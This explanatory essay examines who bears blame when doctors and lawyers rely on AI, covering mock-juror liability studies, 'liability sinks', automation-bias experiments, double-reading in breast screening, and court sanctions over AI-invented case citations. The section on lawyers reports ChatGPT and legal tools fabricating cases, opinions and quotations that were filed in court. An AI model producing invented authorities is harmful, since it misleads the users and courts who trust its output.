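Older experiments with simpler programs give conflicting results on how much the software protects doctors. In *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2008), mock jurors watched a realistic trial on DVD about a patient with possible appendicitis. Using a diagnostic aid did not change the verdict, but jurors who found the doctor liable wanted a harsher punishment if he had gone against its advice. An earlier conference report on the work, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*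 (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), reported that its 655 jurors were more likely to rule against a doctor who ignored the aid when it indicated appendicitis. The 2008 abstract does not repeat that finding, so the effect on punishment is safer to rely on.

In *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (2006), participants found doctors less at fault if they had followed an aid's advice, and found those who defied it about as much at fault as those who had used no aid. This conflicts with the penalty that Bernstein's group found. Nobody has established whether the results differ because the public has come to expect more of software since 2006 or because a flag on a scan affects people differently from a diagnostic score.

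### What the pattern encourages

A doctor who knew these results would be reluctant to disagree with the software. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The easy way to avoid that risk is to order another scan or test, which causes the patient worry and discomfort and raises healthcare costs for everyone.

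The radiology experiments cover only missed findings, but the law also gives doctors a reason to accept the software's flags. A needless scan rarely causes an injury that supports a negligence claim, whereas a missed bleed can disable someone for life. A radiologist worried about lawsuits will therefore tend to accept doubtful flags, including many that a careful colleague would dismiss. On the ward from the earlier example, a junior doctor might likewise give antibiotics to a patient who does not seem to need them, because overriding the sepsis alert would look bad later.

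Pezzo, Nash and colleagues report an experiment in *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid* in which participants did not rate a physician as significantly less competent for not consulting an available aid. Participants rated competence rather than liability, but if jurors thought the same way, a doctor would risk more by reading the software's advice and rejecting it than by never consulting it.

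Some of the incentives are better. A hospital that asks radiologists to form their own opinion first, and can tell a court how often its AI raises false alarms, protects staff who disagree with the AI for good reasons. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the radiology studies, says in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that just telling juries the false-positive rate can influence them a lot. A hospital can provide that rate only if someone has measured it, preferably on the hospital's own patients.

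The percentages do not estimate a doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit. Participants in the treatment studies and the 2026 radiology study answered online after reading a short summary. A real jury hears opposing experts, may watch the doctor under cross-examination, and must deliberate to reach a verdict. Researchers can study deliberation, as in *Diverging Decisions?*, where mock jurors recorded individual verdicts, deliberated for up to 30 minutes, and then returned a group verdict. Deliberation could weaken the penalty for contradicting AI if one juror points out that AI often raises false alarms, or strengthen it if several jurors find the AI's flag damning. The comparisons between versions are more trustworthy than the percentages because every version leaves out the same parts of a trial.

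### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

Long before these experiments, accident researchers had noticed that blame tends to fall on the person nearest the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, analysed several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, along with their media coverage, and used the title phrase for a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. A notice for one of her talks from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains the comparison with a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

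Blame can fall on the person using the software without anyone planning it. Companies and hospitals often reassure the public that a "human in the loop" will always be able to overrule the software. After an accident, that reassurance makes the human the obvious person to blame, even if the system gave them little time or information.

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to English negligence law. A liability sink is a clinician who bears legal liability for software errors that others were better placed to prevent, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a circuit. Lawton describes himself as "a potential liability sink" in the paper's declaration of interests. He is an intensive-care doctor who also runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford.

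The paper explains this mostly by what a claimant has to prove. A patient suing the software company under product liability must identify a defect to win, which is expensive and may be impossible if the system is opaque. Software supplied without hardware also does not appear to count as a product under the main English statute, which dates from 1987. Suing the doctor requires less evidence and a shorter chain of causation, and the doctor's employer is vicariously liable for the negligence and can pay the damages.

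Doctors are not entirely protected when their employer pays the damages, because vicarious liability depends on a finding that the doctor was at fault. A doctor who loses could ask the software company for a contribution, but would then have to prove the company liable, and its contract might rule out such claims. Lawton and colleagues also note that clinicians involved in a serious error can develop depression or post-traumatic stress. Learning from the mistake often helps them recover, but this is hard when nobody can explain the software's part in it.

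Surveys suggest that the public spreads responsibility beyond the doctor more than the law does. Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, asked 1,653 people in Germany about a physician looking for a breast tumour with advice from either an AI or a colleague. Respondents rated the moral responsibility of everyone involved from 0 to 6. They rated the physician highest, at 5.22 with AI advice and 5.02 with a colleague's. But when the physician had followed wrong advice from the AI, they also gave 3.56 to its developers and 3.19 to the hospital's management. They gave the AI 2.72, compared with 4.66 for a colleague who gave the same wrong advice.

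The physician's own score was almost the same whether the physician had wrongly followed the AI or wrongly overruled it. This contrasts sharply with the radiology studies, perhaps partly because the questions took different forms. Mock jurors gave a yes-or-no verdict on one defendant, whereas these respondents could divide responsibility among several parties.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, found that people held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to say they would complain or sue, when AI was involved than when a physician had acted without it. The reaction was milder if the physician had worked interactively with the AI. So doctors seem to become a liability sink more because of the rules about whom patients can easily sue than because the public believes they alone are at fault.

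Many doctors expect to carry the responsibility. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of respondents said the clinician alone was responsible for an adverse event involving AI, and most of the rest included the clinician among those responsible. None thought the developer alone was responsible.

Few cases have reached court, so claims about how often courts will turn clinicians into liability sinks are still predictions. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, the negligence claim survived only against the doctors and their clinic, but the patient's widow had offered no evidence that the software was wrong.

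### Whether it is fair to blame the clinician

The complaint behind both terms is that blaming the clinician is unfair. It has three steps:

1. Blaming someone for a harm is fair only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have known what was likely to follow.
2. A clinician who acts on software advice often lacks one or both.
3. Blaming the clinician alone is therefore often unfair.

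The first step uses the control and knowledge conditions of moral responsibility, and Habli and colleagues qualify each. Lack of control is no excuse if it results from the person's own recklessness, nor is ignorance that results from negligence. For example, a doctor who never found out what a program was for cannot use that ignorance as a defence.

Whether it is fair to blame the doctor depends on what caused the harm. In an example from Lawton and colleagues, software recommends that a patient with diabetes start insulin. The doctor can discuss this with the patient and decides whether to prescribe it, but may not know that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Blaming the doctor is fair if the patient is harmed because the doctor ignored something the patient said, but the doctor could not reasonably have prevented harm caused by the software's lower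 accuracy if nobody had disclosed it.

The word "alone" in the third step suggests that someone else should share the blame, but the first two steps show only that the clinician has an excuse. To complete the argument, one has to find another person who did have control and knowledge, such as a manager who bought the program without asking how it performed for the hospital's own patients.

Defenders of the usual arrangement argue that professionals accept responsibility for their tools when they choose to use them. A surgeon who picks up an unfamiliar instrument cannot blame it for being unfamiliar. A doctor who relies on a program could have asked for its test results or declined to use it, so any ignorance is partly the doctor's fault. This is a good argument when a doctor consults a chatbot on their own phone during a clinic.

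It works much less well if the hospital makes the tool compulsory. For example, every head scan might pass through an AI program before a radiologist opens it, with the result kept in the record. Lawton and colleagues expect many worried clinicians to switch such tools off where they can, but this radiologist did not choose the program and cannot switch it off. The hospital may have installed it years after hiring them, and few people could reasonably resign over a single piece of software, so it is hard to argue that they chose the program by choosing to work there.

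The radiologist still controls how they read the scan and can fairly be blamed for reading it carelessly. But if choosing a tool means accepting responsibility for it, the hospital accepted that responsibility when it chose the tool. Hospitals already treat other equipment this way. They don't expect a doctor who prescribes based on a blood result to have calibrated the laboratory's analyser, though the doctor should notice a result that makes no sense for the patient.

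To give clinicians back some control, Lawton and colleagues suggest software that predicts the results of each treatment option instead of recommending one, so that the doctor and patient can discuss the predictions. They think clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions made that way. Such software would improve doctors' control more than their knowledge, because they may be no better able to check a predicted risk of heart attack than a recommendation to start insulin.

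### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". As Krügel and colleagues summarise his argument, we normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, but neither can predict the behaviour of a machine that keeps adapting. It would be unjust to blame them for something they could not sufficiently control, so nobody is left to blame. Habli and colleagues came close to the same conclusion about the AI Clinician, the sepsis program described earlier.

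The obvious objection is that other responsible people can usually be found. Lawton and colleagues list those who designed the system, commissioned it, signed off its safety and oversaw its running. None of them could have predicted the particular recommendation that harmed a patient, but they can be responsible without having predicted it. A manager who installs a program knowing that it misses one bleed in twenty can foresee that it will eventually miss one, and can decide whether that is acceptable and what staff should do about it. Installing the program without asking for that figure is a familiar kind of negligence.

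This objection is convincing for most hospital software, because somebody could have tested the software before use and monitored its results afterwards. It is weaker for a system that keeps changing in ways nobody monitors, although someone still decided to allow its use with patients. Sometimes a patient will be harmed even though everyone acted reasonably. Such cases have always occurred in medicine, and they call for compensation or better treatment more than for someone to blame. In practice, responsibility is hard to establish when it is spread over a dozen people in three organisations, so claimants pursue the doctor instead.

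Other philosophers accept that there is a gap but disagree about what to do about it, and Krügel and colleagues describe several of their proposals. Christian List argues that society could treat AI systems as responsible, as it does companies. But a program, unlike a company, has no assets with which to compensate a patient. Maximilian Kiener suggests that people could voluntarily make themselves answerable for harm that was not their fault. That might mean a lot to a grieving family, but an institution can hardly depend on volunteers. John Danaher thinks a gap may occasionally be welcome, because it relieves people of tragic choices that have no good answer.

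In the German survey, respondents assigned the people involved less responsibility in total when an AI replaced the human colleague, an average of 13.70 points instead of 15.77 after a wrong diagnosis. The AI received almost exactly the difference. Krügel and colleagues suspect that if some of the blame shifts to software, doctors and managers may come to tolerate wrong diagnoses more easily. They could not test this, because they only asked members of the public to judge other people's decisions.

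## How expecting to answer to other people changes a decision

The fear that doctors will tolerate more wrong diagnoses once some of the blame falls on software rests on the assumption that people decide more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. Psychologists have studied this assumption for decades and found that it holds only under certain conditions. Courts have, in effect, been testing it too by penalising lawyers who cite cases invented by AI.

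### Four ways accountability can protect people

The junior doctor in the ward example knows that the consultant will ask about the night's decisions in the morning, and so may examine the patient again before overriding the alert. The doctor also has a personal reason to refuse a wrong instruction, such as a software-drafted order for a dangerous dose, because the doctor would have to defend signing it. When something does go wrong, somebody has to find out what happened in order to explain it, and the ward may then correct the cause. The patient's family can also demand reasons from a person who is obliged to give them.

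*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that research on human oversight mostly concerns the person who uses the system. It argues that the central question is whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. A hospital can supervise its staff's use of a system well and still give patients and families little chance to do this. For example, a consultant might question the junior doctor closely and change how the ward handles alerts, while the family hears only that staff followed the protocol.

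Some of these effects depend on having something to lose, so software, which bears no consequences, cannot supply them. Opening an inquiry into a fatal dose does not by itself change how the program that recommended it runs. Software can block an order, as many prescribing systems do with extreme doses, but people choose where the block applies and can switch it off. It can also print an explanation, but that is of little use to a family if nobody with the power to change the decision has to stand by it.

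However, a hospital can test a program on ten thousand old cases before any patient depends on it, which it cannot do with a newly qualified doctor. If the developer finds a fault, one update can correct every copy. When a hospital learns from one doctor's mistake, it has to teach the lesson to hundreds of others, and some will forget it. The hospital can also withdraw a program overnight without a disciplinary hearing.

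An experiment that Skitka described in the NASA report *Automation* gives this view some support. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map in a simulated flight, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and the other instruments could not. They still responded correctly to more of the 100 events than students without the aid, 88.67 against 83.68.

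People have to test, correct and withdraw software, and a company is more likely to test thoroughly if it will have to answer for what it missed. When software is reliable, therefore, less depends on the junior doctor's care and more on the care of whoever built and bought the program. The doctor is still left with the cases that testing did not cover. Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that such systems can weaken a user's sense of moral agency and so erode accountability. If she is right, the doctor may be least careful in the cases that were never tested.

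### When accountability improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on how accountability affects judgements and choices. They found that it can reduce a bias, leave it alone or make it worse. It is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, and when the audience:

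- has views they do not know;
- cares about accuracy;
- judges how they reached the decision more than how it turned out;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

Psychologists define accountability more narrowly than Bovens does, usually as pressure to justify a judgement or decision, as Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. A student who has to explain some answers to an experimenter feels that pressure but has little to lose. Such experiments therefore show the effect of expecting to explain a decision, and the risk of losing a career might have a different effect as well as a larger one.

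Timing matters because people who have already made a decision have a reason to defend it. If the junior doctor overrides the alert and only then hears that the consultant wants an explanation, the doctor is likely to focus on justifying the override. This can waste time and harm the patient. If the patient's heart rate rises at five in the morning, the doctor may hesitate to act because doing so would mean admitting that the decision at three was wrong.

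People tend to conform when they know what the person they answer to thinks. Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises work from 1985 in which Tetlock assumed that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. The easiest way is to adopt the other person's view. For example, a junior doctor would tend to follow a software alert if their consultant trusts the software and ignore it if the consultant doesn't, without having to think much about the patient.

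*Do the Right Thing* found something similar outside the laboratory, among staff of several advertising agencies who took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Unlike most experimental subjects, these staff had worked with such people for years. Junior doctors also learn quickly what their seniors like to hear, so the condition that the audience's views are unknown is probably the hardest for a hospital to meet.

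The audience may also care about something other than accuracy. A manager who asks every morning how long staff took to respond to alerts will get quick responses, even if the decisions get worse.

An audience can judge a decision by its results (outcome accountability) or by how the person reached it (process accountability). Results are what matter to patients, but a patient can die even when the doctor's decision was sound. A doctor who expects to be judged on that death has reason to choose whatever would look best afterwards, or to avoid choosing by ordering another test or waiting for someone senior, which can be a fatal delay for a patient with sepsis.

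*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on how managers should evaluate employees, reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of judging process, then identifies blind spots in that research. One difficulty is that people can follow a process without thinking. If a hospital requires a note that the doctor "reviewed the alert and examined the patient", doctors will write it whether or not they thought carefully about the case. Judging process also helps only while the process is good, and hospitals often discover from results that it is not.

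Negligence law mixes the two, because it judges the doctor's process but only after a patient has come to harm. The mock jurors described earlier were harsher on radiologists when the software had found the missed bleed, which suggests that it is hard to keep the result out of the judgement.

An audience that knows little about the subject cannot distinguish careful reasoning from a plausible story such as "the software recommended it." Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, note that officials adopt algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions. People have little reason to tell an audience more than the minimum if they think it has no good reason to ask or is looking for a scapegoat. Hall (2015) lists some problems researchers have linked to accountability when it works badly, including wasted resources, flawed performance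 evaluations and more stereotyping by age.

### Experiments with automated aids

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability makes people check automated advice. They again had students work with an imperfect aid, but made them accountable for different things. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid had not announced and followed fewer wrong instructions. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same effect. A hospital that wants staff to check the software therefore has to hold them accountable for the accuracy of their decisions, not just their response times.

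The result was less encouraging with professionals. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in automated cockpits, where they could make the same two kinds of error. Holding some pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it.

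One explanation is that pilots already feel accountable because their licences and lives depend on flying well, so an experimenter's request for an explanation adds almost nothing. That would apply to most doctors too. The finding about the pilots' own sense of accountability is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers found it after the experiment and did not assign pilots to feel more or less accountable. Conscientious pilots may both check more and describe themselves as more accountable. If the feeling does cause the checking, a hospital would need to cultivate it over years of training, and requiring doctors to sign another form would do little.

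*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* is closer to the result with students. In it, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. The study was small, and again the participants had no professional reputation to protect.

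*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that much of the automation bias in earlier studies may come from participants who had no incentive to review the advice. It found evidence of the bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. In several of the nine, online workers paid by the task judged matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker where experts did work that resembled their own jobs. Expertise could explain the difference just as well, since these experts both knew more and cared more.

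Direct replications with current AI are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability, the task and the interface as factors that appear to affect the size of automation bias. The closest recent experiment, which PsyPost described in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, used money as an incentive. Half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest, but still accepted most of it. The design also doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the instant feedback, which a doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert does not get.

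*Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) had 810 people separate facts about food from myths, and measured how inclined each was to leave decisions to others. Those with a stronger inclination were more likely to ask for the AI's information and reported relying on it more. If this also holds for professionals, those most anxious to avoid answering for a decision may check the software least. The study did not make anyone accountable, so it cannot show that pressure from superiors produces the same behaviour.

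Two ongoing studies should provide better evidence. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, varies whether people are accountable for an AI tool's errors while they forecast product demand. It is due to run until December 2027. Researchers at Clemson University are testing fines for wrong answers in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* and had not posted results by mid-September 2026.

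Real scrutiny might make officials less likely to favour advice that fits stereotypes. In one experiment reported in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, participants were more likely to follow advice when it matched stereotypes about a group. The researchers did not find this pattern when they then tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used to check childcare benefits. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination, but the civil servants could also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

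### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts provide a much larger, though less controlled, test. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a client suing an airline in New York filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such cases, records that the lawyers stood by the citations when the airline and the court questioned them, and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He ordered two of them and their firm to pay a total of $5,000, and to write to their client and to every judge named on an invented opinion.

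A lawyer filing a brief faces an audience that meets Lerner and Tetlock's conditions better than most. The lawyer knows beforehand that a judge and an opponent will read the brief, and both can look up every citation and have an obvious right to ask about it. American courts also judge the process, because Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires whoever signs a filing to have made a reasonable inquiry first. A lawyer can therefore break the rule even when the argument is correct. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin says that lawyers who cite invented cases sometimes still win, because they were right on the merits. Checking that a case exists takes minutes and is far easier than checking a prediction of sepsis. If accountability can make anyone verify what software produces, it should make lawyers verify their citations.

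Like many people, the programmer Simon Willison thought in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Willison (2025) called that assumption naive in a post about Charlotin's database of such cases, which then held 116. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. It had listed 1,455 on 17 May, so Charlotin had added about five a day since then.

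The total includes warnings as well as punishments, and 885 of the American entries concern people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose and may never have heard that AI invents cases. Vaquill counted 587 American entries that involve a lawyer. Four date from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026.

These figures do not show that sanctions fail to deter. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the share that contain invented cases is unknown. If AI-assisted filings tripled in a year while the number of lawyers caught doubled, the number caught per filing would have fallen by a third. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for the problem, so courts now probably catch errors that would have gone unnoticed in 2023. The database also cannot include lawyers who began checking every citation after reading about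 *Mata*.

Still, deterrence does not seem to be working well. The number of cases involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. Lawyers' use of AI is unlikely to have grown that fast, so either lawyers became more careless or courts became much better at noticing. A random audit of court filings, repeated each year, could settle which, as could comparing courts that require lawyers to certify their citations with similar courts that do not.

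The penalties are part of the explanation. The median penalty is $3,000 among the lawyers' cases that list a dollar figure, and only 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that similar errors have drawn penalties ranging from a warning to a suspension, and suggests that this inconsistency may encourage some people to take the risk.

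Heavier fines would do little to deter lawyers who do not realise they are taking a risk. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found the writing assistant Grammarly among the tools involved, so some people may have got into trouble while proofreading. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which AI products built for legal research produced false information 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. Checking that a case exists would not catch every error. Legal Reader describes an analysis of 3,609 errors in which 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations, and a lawyer would have had to read the decision to catch these.

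Some lawyers keep filing false citations even after a judge has questioned them. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The judge demanded an explanation, and the lawyer's response contained another false citation. He then filed another brief with one more while the matter was still pending. He had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

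Courts have had more influence on what lawyers do after a mistake, or have at least made the incentive to admit it clear. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), an appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, fined them $2,500 each, and also indicated that an early admission might have reduced the penalty. The same incentive can lead lawyers to correct only as much as they need to protect themselves. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing were false. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

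### Lawyers who answer for other people's work

Lawyers do not always write the filings that carry their names. In the *LiveVideo* rulings, from another New York case, a lawyer had let other people use his login to file papers that he did not write, review or authorise. One of them still contained a line in which an AI tool offered "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The magistrate judge held that he could not delegate his duties under Rule 11. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026), she treated the AI drafting as evidence that he had abandoned those duties, and based her recommended sanctions on this abandonment and on the lawsuit's improper purpose. In September 2025 a district judge adopted her recommendations, imposed a financial penalty on the lawyer and his client jointly, and referred him to the court's grievance committee.

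Under the ruling, a lawyer cannot escape fault for a document by saying he never read it. A supervising partner who signs an associate's brief without checking it is in much the same position. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 requires lawyers in management to set clear policies on AI, even if they sign nothing. In *Lnu* the court imposed a certification requirement on the whole firm for two years, which reminds everyone there, before they file, that they will have to answer for the citations.

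Firms can protect themselves by having a good process. According to Brinsa, the lawyer who removed the quotation marks led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had its own AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The court penalised only him, ordering him to pay $2,500. That seems fair if the firm also checked whether people followed the policy. If courts excuse firms merely for having a policy, firms will write one and leave the checking to whoever signs.

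The client can lose more than any of the lawyers. In *Flycatcher*, the judge entered a default judgment against the defendant because of how its lawyer had behaved. The lawyer later had to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the false citations.

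## How review by seniors and colleagues catches errors, and how rank prevents it

A law firm may have only one partner check a brief before it goes to court, while several people in a hospital can catch a mistaken order. But each of them sees different information, and some have to challenge a more senior person to stop the order.

### Five checks on one order

Suppose the sepsis software in the ward example also drafts an order for gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. It calculates the dose from a kidney test done before the operation. The patient's kidneys have been failing since then, so the dose is too high. The junior doctor signs the order at half past three in the morning. A typical hospital has five chances to catch the error.

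| Check | What information arrives | What the reviewer can change | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's query | The order, the patient in person, tonight's observations | Can hold the dose and question it, but not rewrite the order | A note of the query, if the nurse writes one |
| Pharmacist's review | The order, other drugs, allergies, blood results, but often not the patient | Can ask the doctor for another dose or drug | The pharmacist's comment and the doctor's reply |
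| Junior doctor's escalation | The consultant hears the junior's summary by phone | The consultant can change tonight's plan or come in | The junior's note of the advice |
| Consultant's sign-off | The patient, the notes and the junior's account, usually next morning | All later treatment, but not the doses already given | A signed entry, which may not show what the consultant looked at |
| Morbidity and mortality conference | The notes, any software logs, what staff remember, and the outcome | Protocols, training and software settings for future patients | Minutes and a list of actions |

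The nurse may notice that the patient has passed hardly any urine since midnight, a sign of failing kidneys. The pharmacist knows more about doses but may not see the order until the morning, after the first dose. The consultant has the most power to change the plan, but over the phone learns only what the junior doctor thinks is worth mentioning. If the junior says "I've started gentamicin for sepsis", the consultant has no particular reason to ask which kidney test the software used.

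At a morbidity and mortality conference, clinicians review deaths and complications to learn from them. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they ask what staff knew at each step and why staff did or did not order a test. If software contributed to the decision, the reviewers also need to know which options it evaluated and which results changed its assessment. A language model's written explanation may leave out the findings that led to its answer.

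Bao and colleagues built a program that records a probability for every option at each step. In a test on the records of 546 emergency admissions, it diagnosed 86.5% correctly. One patient had abdominal pain but no longer had a gallbladder. From the history alone, the program gave gallbladder inflammation a probability of 0.89 and a blood clot in the lungs, the correct diagnosis, only 0.05. The clot's probability rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can also remove a result and run the case again to see whether it mattered.

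A log like this would show the conference why the software drafted the gentamicin order, but only the junior doctor can explain why they signed it. Staff do not always volunteer this kind of information. In an older survey published by Jones & Bartlett Learning, 36% of the nurses who responded had at some point failed to report an error because they feared the consequences.

### Why the checks need to be independent

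If two reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous orders and their misses are independent, then out of 100 such orders the first reviewer lets 20 through and the second catches 16 of those, so four reach patients. But if both rely on the same software output, and the software misses 20, the second reviewer may catch none of them, in which case the second review adds no protection.

Most pairs of reviewers are somewhere in between. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share of errors that passes both is:

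p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, the share they both miss is 4% plus 16% times r, the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, 12% of errors get past both, three times as many as if the reviewers were independent.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this overlap on their own cases before they adopt a language model as a second check. In their invented example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but the hospital finds 1.5%. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.1, so even a slight tendency to fail on the same cases can double the errors that neither catches.

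Two reviewers can fail on the same case without influencing each other, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each went through a million tests. The versions failed on the same tests substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

A single hospital would struggle to show that its clinicians and its software make errors independently. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if it and the clinician are both wrong more than 1.2 times as often as independence predicts, and collecting more cases if the result is too uncertain. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits of 20,000. Hospitals would probably have to pool their cases, even though the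 overlap in errors may differ from one hospital to another.

### Whether a second reader who sees the AI's output stays independent

Some of the best evidence on review by colleagues comes from breast screening, because many European programmes have two people read every mammogram, and later tests show which women had cancer. Second readers influenced the results before AI arrived. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covered 1.1 million women at 43 English screening centres. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, knowing this made almost no difference to the second reader's decision.

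The centres that hid the first decision did not find clearly more or fewer cancers. They may have differed from the other centres in other ways, since even their first readers recalled fewer women. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that UK reporting systems allow second readers to unblind themselves, so the first decision may not always stay hidden.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. The radiologists could see the first reader's marks, and in about half the readings the first reader was AI. When the first reader had found a cancer, the second reader missed it in 13 of 316 readings (4%). When the first reader had missed a cancer, the second reader also missed it in 32 of 52 readings (62%).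 Part of this gap must come from cancers that are hard for anyone to see. The study can't show how large that part is, because every second reader saw the first reader's marks.

After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the radiologists' odds of reaching a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had made that reading as when a colleague had, mainly because they rejected the AI's false alarms. They also corrected more errors when they knew who or what had made the first reading (19.1%, against 13.6% when they did not). But all 13 of the correct marks they dismissed came from the AI rather than a colleague.

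Other experiments found much more deference. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms and the AI's suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

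These figures can be used to estimate how often a junior and the senior reviewing their work would both be wrong after seeing the same advice. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 3.6% of cases at the higher accuracy rates, close to the 4% in the example above. At the lower rates, both would be wrong in about 44%, even if the senior ignored the junior's opinion. Experience helps, but it does not make up for both people having seen the same bad advice.

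The effect is not always so large. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and adopting its error harmed the pathologist's reading in only 12. The errors were the program's own rather than planted by researchers, and they may have been easier to recognise. By contrast, in a randomised trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, physicians lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when a language model gave them incorrect recommendations, despite 20 hours of training in AI.

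An AI can also mislead readers by missing something. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported a University of Nottingham eye-tracking study in which readers searched the image less, and paused less often, when the AI had failed to highlight the lesion. A second reader who searches this way is likely to miss the same lesion as the software.

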